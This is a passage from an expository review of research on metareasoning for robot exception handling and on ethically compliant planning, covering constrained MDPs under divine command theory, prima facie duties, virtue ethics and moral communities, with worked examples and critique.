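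Svegliato and colleagues applied the method to planetary exploration, and they report in their abstract that it was effective in simulation, without giving figures. A rover is a sensible test case because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so the rover can hardly call on a human driver when it meets danger. But the people who build a simulated planet generally also decide which dangers it contains, so success there indicates that the processes and the resolver work together on dangers of those kinds. A simulation can't settle how well the severity ratings would match the damage to a real rover.

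### Exceptions that nobody listed

Both designs are limited by what their designers foresee. The 2019 controller has a fixed set of exceptions, and each safety process addresses a concern somebody specified.

The system Svegliato and colleagues describe always includes a handler that asks a person for help with any exception that has no handler of its own. As designers add handlers, the system should need people less often. The researchers also advise making each handler cover a broad class of exceptions, so that one for static obstacles can deal with a skip or a fallen tree even if nobody listed those obstacles in advance. They concede that there will always be exceptions that a system cannot resolve properly.

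This answer works if the system can detect an unfamiliar situation, which is hard. The driving model allows for no obstacle or a static, dynamic or erratic one, and Bayes' rule can only divide probability among these four possibilities. Suppose a reading of "blocking and not moving" has probability 0.8 for a static obstacle, 0.3 for a dynamic one and 0.2 for an erratic one, and that the three are equally likely at first. After three such readings, the belief in a static obstacle is about 0.94. A fallen power line would give the same readings and therefore the same high belief in a static obstacle, so the controller would select the handler whose policy is to drive past.

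The system can also call the driver when its belief is uncertain, but here it is confident. Adding "something else" to the list would help, although the designer would then have to estimate which signals an unknown object would produce. In the simulation, the system called the driver for all three unrecognised obstacles, as intended. This result supports the approach for objects that the car can identify as unfamiliar, but doesn't show how often it would mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one.

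Asking for help also takes time. The driver-only figures imply that each transfer took the car out of autonomous control for about 30 seconds, roughly half of which was the handover. If all 12 obstacles had been of unlisted kinds, the car with every handler would have done about as badly as the car that could only transfer control to the driver.

Unlisted safety concerns are even harder to handle, because they may give no sign that anything is wrong. Saisubramanian distinguishes missing information that matters to the task, typically a "known unknown", from missing details that don't affect the task but lead to side effects, typically "unknown unknowns". A robot that can't get through a door will find out that it has failed, but one that scratches the floor on every trip can still deliver its parcels on time. Unless a process monitors the floor, the damage will continue until a person complains.

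Saisubramanian's group uses such complaints and other feedback about side effects to learn a model that generalises to new situations, then plans to avoid the harm without much loss to the task. The designer doesn't have to list the side effects beforehand, but somebody has to notice them, usually after the system has caused some. Learning from harm already done is acceptable when the harm is a scratched floor, but much less so when it is a collision.

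Other researchers have tried to detect problems without identifying their cause. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), by Sadegh Rabiee and colleagues, has a robot learn when its perception is likely to be wrong and use this to predict where its plans will fail. The method needs no list of failure types and outperformed a statistical baseline in simulation. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, addresses vision systems that become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data by combining a monitor with a controller that has a safe fallback. Both approaches focus on perception errors, so they would not help a robot that sees a wet floor correctly but has no model of slipping.

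A fallback can also be generic. *Using Metareasoning on a Mobile Ground Robot to Recover from Path Planning Failures* (Molnar, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that switches to a different path planner whenever the current one cannot find a feasible route. In simulations of several scenarios, the robot failed less often and completed missions faster. Because the failure itself triggers the switch, the robot does not need a belief about what went wrong. The method therefore covers causes that nobody listed, as long as they leave the planner without a route. It does not protect the robot when the planner finds a dangerous route, and the robot may try an unsuitable planner when it could have chosen a better response with a diagnosis.

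Some failures also originate inside the robot. Molnar (2024), in *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots*, notes that path planners that are perfect in theory sometimes fail because of how they interact with perception, mapping and the choice of goals. A list of obstacles would not include such failures. Switching planners may resolve them, but if the map shows a wall that doesn't exist, a new planner using the same map will also be blocked.

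People also typically design robots' recovery behaviours, such as retrying the last step or backtracking, for failures they anticipate, according to *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (2022). That paper uses reinforcement learning to produce recoveries instead, which could reduce the work of writing a handler for each exception. The robot still needs experience of the failure, or of something like it, before it can depend on a learned recovery.

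## Ethics: constraining a policy by a moral principle

Svegliato's work on ethics was apparently separate from the dissertation. His two-page thesis outline, in the *1st Doctoral Consortium at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists five contributions, none of which concerns ethics. The outline mentions ethics only in the acknowledgements, where he cites a separate conference paper. The outline predates the defence by more than a year, so he could have added a chapter on ethics later.

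*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed keeping a system's task separate from its moral requirements. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, the 2021 paper that won the AAAI award, developed the idea.

### Separating the task from the moral requirement

The usual way to make a system behave better is to add penalties to its reward function. Suppose the delivery robot's 10-minute route passes through the building's medical room, where patients expect privacy, and the only other route takes 13 minutes. With a 2-minute penalty for entering the medical room, the robot still goes through it, because 12 is less than 13. With a 4-minute penalty, it takes the detour, but if a crowd lengthens the detour to 15 minutes, it goes through the medical room again. Any fixed penalty fails once the detour is long enough. Svegliato and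 colleagues add that small changes to a reward function can greatly change behaviour, and that a single function measures the task and the moral requirement on the same scale, which may not suit them.

Their alternative, an ethically compliant autonomous system, has three parts, written ⟨D, E, ρ⟩:

- D is the decision model, which describes only the task. For the robot, it is an MDP with the building's layout and travel times.
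- E is the ethical context, the information needed to judge the robot's behaviour, such as a list of rooms it must keep out of.
- ρ is the moral principle, a function that takes a policy and returns true or false.

The system then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π),

where V^π is the value of the policy for the task. The robot now takes the 13-minute route, and still takes a permitted route if the crowd makes it 15. Compliance costs 3 minutes, or 30%. If every route went through the medical room, no policy would satisfy ρ. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the design.

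The "price of morality" measures the value lost by complying with the principle. It is the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best policy and the best moral policy. For the robot, this can be more than 3 minutes. If the robot starts outside the medical room with its destination just beyond, the direct way might take 1 minute and the permitted way 9, which makes the price of morality 8 minutes. The 2020 paper gives a small demonstration in a simulated library, where a robot has duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people. The price of morality there was 12.7, or 15.2%.

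The system finds the policy by solving a linear program in which each variable μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The program has constraints that keep these numbers consistent with the transition probabilities, and the moral principle adds another. If that added constraint is linear in μ, standard solvers can still solve the program.

### Three ethical frameworks

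The 2021 paper turns three theories from moral philosophy into linear constraints.

Divine command theory holds that an action is right or wrong because a divine entity commands or forbids it. The ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and a policy is moral if

T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every f in F.

The probability of entering a forbidden state must be exactly zero. If the robot has a 1% chance of sliding into the medical room when it turns in the corridor outside, it is not allowed to turn there, no matter how much time this adds. The formula does not depend on where the prohibitions come from, so a list from a safety manual would work as well as a list of divine commands.

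Prima facie duties come from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties that can conflict, none of them absolute. The ethical context contains a set of duties, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. A policy is moral if

Σ d(s) J^π(s) ≤ τ, with J^π(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) [ Σ φ(δ, s′) + J^π(s′) ],

where d(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the innermost sum covers the duties that the robot neglects in s′. J^π(s) is therefore the total penalty the robot can expect from s onwards. Suppose that entering the medical room carries a penalty of 4 and the tolerance is 2. The best policy then chooses at random, taking the short route on half of its trips, for an expected penalty of 2 and an average time of 11.5 minutes. A limit on an average is reasonable for small discourtesies, but it gives no protection to the particular patient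 whom the robot disturbs.

Virtue ethics judges an action by whether a virtuous person would perform it in a similar situation. The ethical context is a set M of moral trajectories, which are records of what an exemplary agent did, and a policy is moral if

for every state s, some trajectory in M contains s followed by the action π(s).

The robot may only copy the exemplars, so it has no permitted action in a situation that none of them faced. The rule also applies to each step separately, so the robot can follow one exemplar to a junction and another from there on, even if neither would have approved of the whole journey.

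Svegliato and colleagues say these frameworks are simplified and may miss nuances of the ethical theories. A system that satisfies one of them obeys a formal rule inspired by an ethical theory, but it may not comply with the theory itself.

### Simulated driving and a study of developers

The first test used a self-driving car in a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road the car encounters light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives at the limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The table gives the price of morality on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

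| Framework | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
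| Virtue ethics | Cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive examples | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The stricter version of divine command theory and the cautious version of virtue ethics have the same price of morality on every journey. The cautious examples show a car driving at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, which are also the fastest speeds that the stricter prohibitions allow. Two theories that philosophers regard as rivals can thus produce the same driving, and the details that a developer puts into the ethical context matter more than the theory's name.

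The last row doesn't fit the definition of virtue ethics, under which adding examples can only permit more actions and so should never raise the price. Yet adding the proactive examples, which avoid highways and crowded places, raises the price on the second journey from 22% to 94%. Presumably the experiment used these examples as an extra restriction, so that the car had to be cautious and also avoid those places.

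The second test was a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics, who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. They had to make a car meet two requirements. It could speed in light traffic, or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey in expectation, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did this once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the ethical context for prima facie duties, in random order.

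Every policy produced with the ethical context met the requirements and was as fast as they allowed, with exactly one expected violation. Most of the policies produced by changing the reward function either broke the limit or were slower than necessary. The experts also finished sooner with the ethical context, taking 24 minutes on average compared with 45 for changing the reward function.

The study had only seven participants, and its requirements suited the new method. "At most once in expectation" is a limit on an expected total, which is what the framework for prima facie duties takes as input. A reward function can only penalize each violation, and the number of violations then depends on how much time each would save on a given journey. The study is good evidence that developers should enforce a limit as a constraint. It doesn't test the harder job of turning a moral concern into a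 numerical limit, because the researchers had done that for the participants.

### Counting other people's interests

None of the three frameworks lists whose interests count. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), added a moral community, the set of agents whose welfare the system has to consider. The ethical context can now include a model of each member's possible states and how good each state is for that member. This allows three more frameworks, each with a tolerance τ:

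- Under act utilitarianism, the system must choose an action whose total expected value for all members is within τ of the highest possible.
- Under the Golden Rule, it may not choose an action that lowers any member's expected value by more than τ.
- Under the veil of ignorance, named after John Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own position, the system may not be better or worse off by more than τ than a member whose situation differs only in "veiled" features, such as which lane a car is in.

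Suppose that letting a queue of cars merge delays one driver by 3 minutes and saves ten others a minute each. Act utilitarianism favours this over doing nothing because the total gain is 7 minutes, but the Golden Rule with a tolerance of 2 forbids it.

Nashed and colleagues compared the frameworks on a simulated road where two lanes become one, and a car with right of way either lets another in or continues. Under act utilitarianism, the car always gave way at tolerances below 1.8, sometimes between 1.8 and 3.8, and never above 3.8. Under the Golden Rule, it sometimes gave way below 0.48 and never above. No policy satisfied the veil of ignorance until the tolerance reached a threshold between 1.5 and 1.78, depending on the veiled features.

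Svegliato counts it as an advantage that an ethical framework can fail to produce a policy. With a risk of accidents added, the Golden Rule ruled out every policy at tolerances below 0.5, so the developers would have to think again. Act utilitarianism always produces a policy, since some action is always the least bad.

Another test replaced the model of how the car's actions affect other cars with uninformative guesses. The car then never gave way under act utilitarianism or the Golden Rule, at any tolerance. It still satisfied its moral constraint, because the constraint depends only on the effects the model predicts.

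A paper accepted at ICRA in January 2024 extends ethically compliant systems to partial observability, where the system has only a belief about its state. Absolute prohibitions are harder to apply here. If the delivery robot can't rule out that the next door leads to the medical room, a rule that requires this probability to be zero may forbid every door, so the designer has to decide how small a probability is acceptable.

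### Is ethical compliance metareasoning?

The AAAI paper uses the word "metareasoning" for another group's method of reasoning over several logics, but not for its own method. Metareasoning in the dissertation's sense requires a process that monitors and adjusts the system's reasoning while the system runs. According to *Metareasoning*, such monitoring can include collecting data on how decision algorithms perform and diagnosing the reasoning behind a failure. An ethically compliant system does neither of these; the solver computes a policy with the moral constraint in place, and the robot carries it out.

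Constraining a policy by a moral principle is arguably metareasoning in the broad sense of "reasoning about reasoning", the definition given in the notice of Bhatia's defence at UMass Amherst. A moral principle ρ applies to policies, which are the products of planning, whereas a reward applies to states and actions in the world. A system that separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones is therefore, in a sense, evaluating its own reasoning. The constraint also controls what the planner can produce, much as a stopping rule controls how long it runs.

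This broader sense of metareasoning includes too much. A requirement to arrive with at least 10% of the battery left is also a condition on policies, but few people would call it metareasoning. For divine command theory, a designer could get exactly the same behaviour by deleting from the MDP every action that might lead to a forbidden state, which would leave nothing outside the object level. Constrained planning is a more accurate name for ethical compliance.

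Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, an older design, comes closer to metareasoning. As the system runs, it classifies each action as required, permitted or prohibited. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor evaluates only the immediate action. It might let the robot go down a corridor that leads only to the medical room and then stop it at the door, whereas a planner with the constraint built in would never send it there. Planning ahead is the main advantage of their approach, which requires no monitoring.

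Monitoring could still be useful. Suppose the robot's policy has an expected penalty of 1.5 a day, within a tolerance of 2, but an unusual crowd has pushed the actual penalty to 6 by noon. The robot continues as before because its state does not record past penalties. A meta-level process could detect the excess and have the planner compute a stricter policy for the afternoon. The safety monitors in Svegliato's thesis outline are closer to this because they restrict the main process's actions during execution. A system that combined such a monitor with a moral principle would count as metareasoning, but the published definition does not include a monitor.

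### Who chooses the principle

Developers still have to choose the principle and encode it, so a critic can object that the method only moves the ethical problem to them. In the 2020 paper, engineers choose the decision model and an ethicist chooses how to represent the ethical context. The 2021 paper gives both jobs to "a developer", who may know as little about ethics as the participants in the user study. Developers also have no agreed list of harms to rely on. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, note that different research communities have conceptualised the harms of automated decisions independently.

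Svegliato and colleagues largely accept the objection. They say their approach does not replace careful deliberation about which theory, framework and settings to use, and that mistakes in any of these can still lead to harm. They want developers to consult the people affected throughout and to document the moral requirements for users. For a car, developers might state in the manual that it takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife. They also warn developers against choosing a system because it is easy to implement. That warning applies to their own paper, which covers three theories with convenient linear constraints and leaves utilitarianism and Kantianism for later.

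The reply is reasonable because a separate ethical context lets other people inspect the choices. A regulator can check a list of forbidden rooms far more easily than the weights in a reward function. But a separate context doesn't settle what to do when people disagree. Svegliato and colleagues suggest requiring a policy to satisfy several principles at once, but each added principle leaves fewer policies to choose from. If the medical staff keep the robot out of their room and the fire officer bars it from the detour, it has no permitted way to deliver the parcel.

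*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner weigh several moral theories, which a designer can rank. In its test case, Hal urgently needs insulin, and the planner must decide whether he should steal it from Carla. When Hal's egoism and Carla's altruism had equal rank, the planner chose theft and reported a moral dilemma. Adding a law against stealing made the choice less acceptable but did not change it. The planner can therefore act when theories conflict and indicate how serious the conflict is, but a person has to choose the theories and their ranks.
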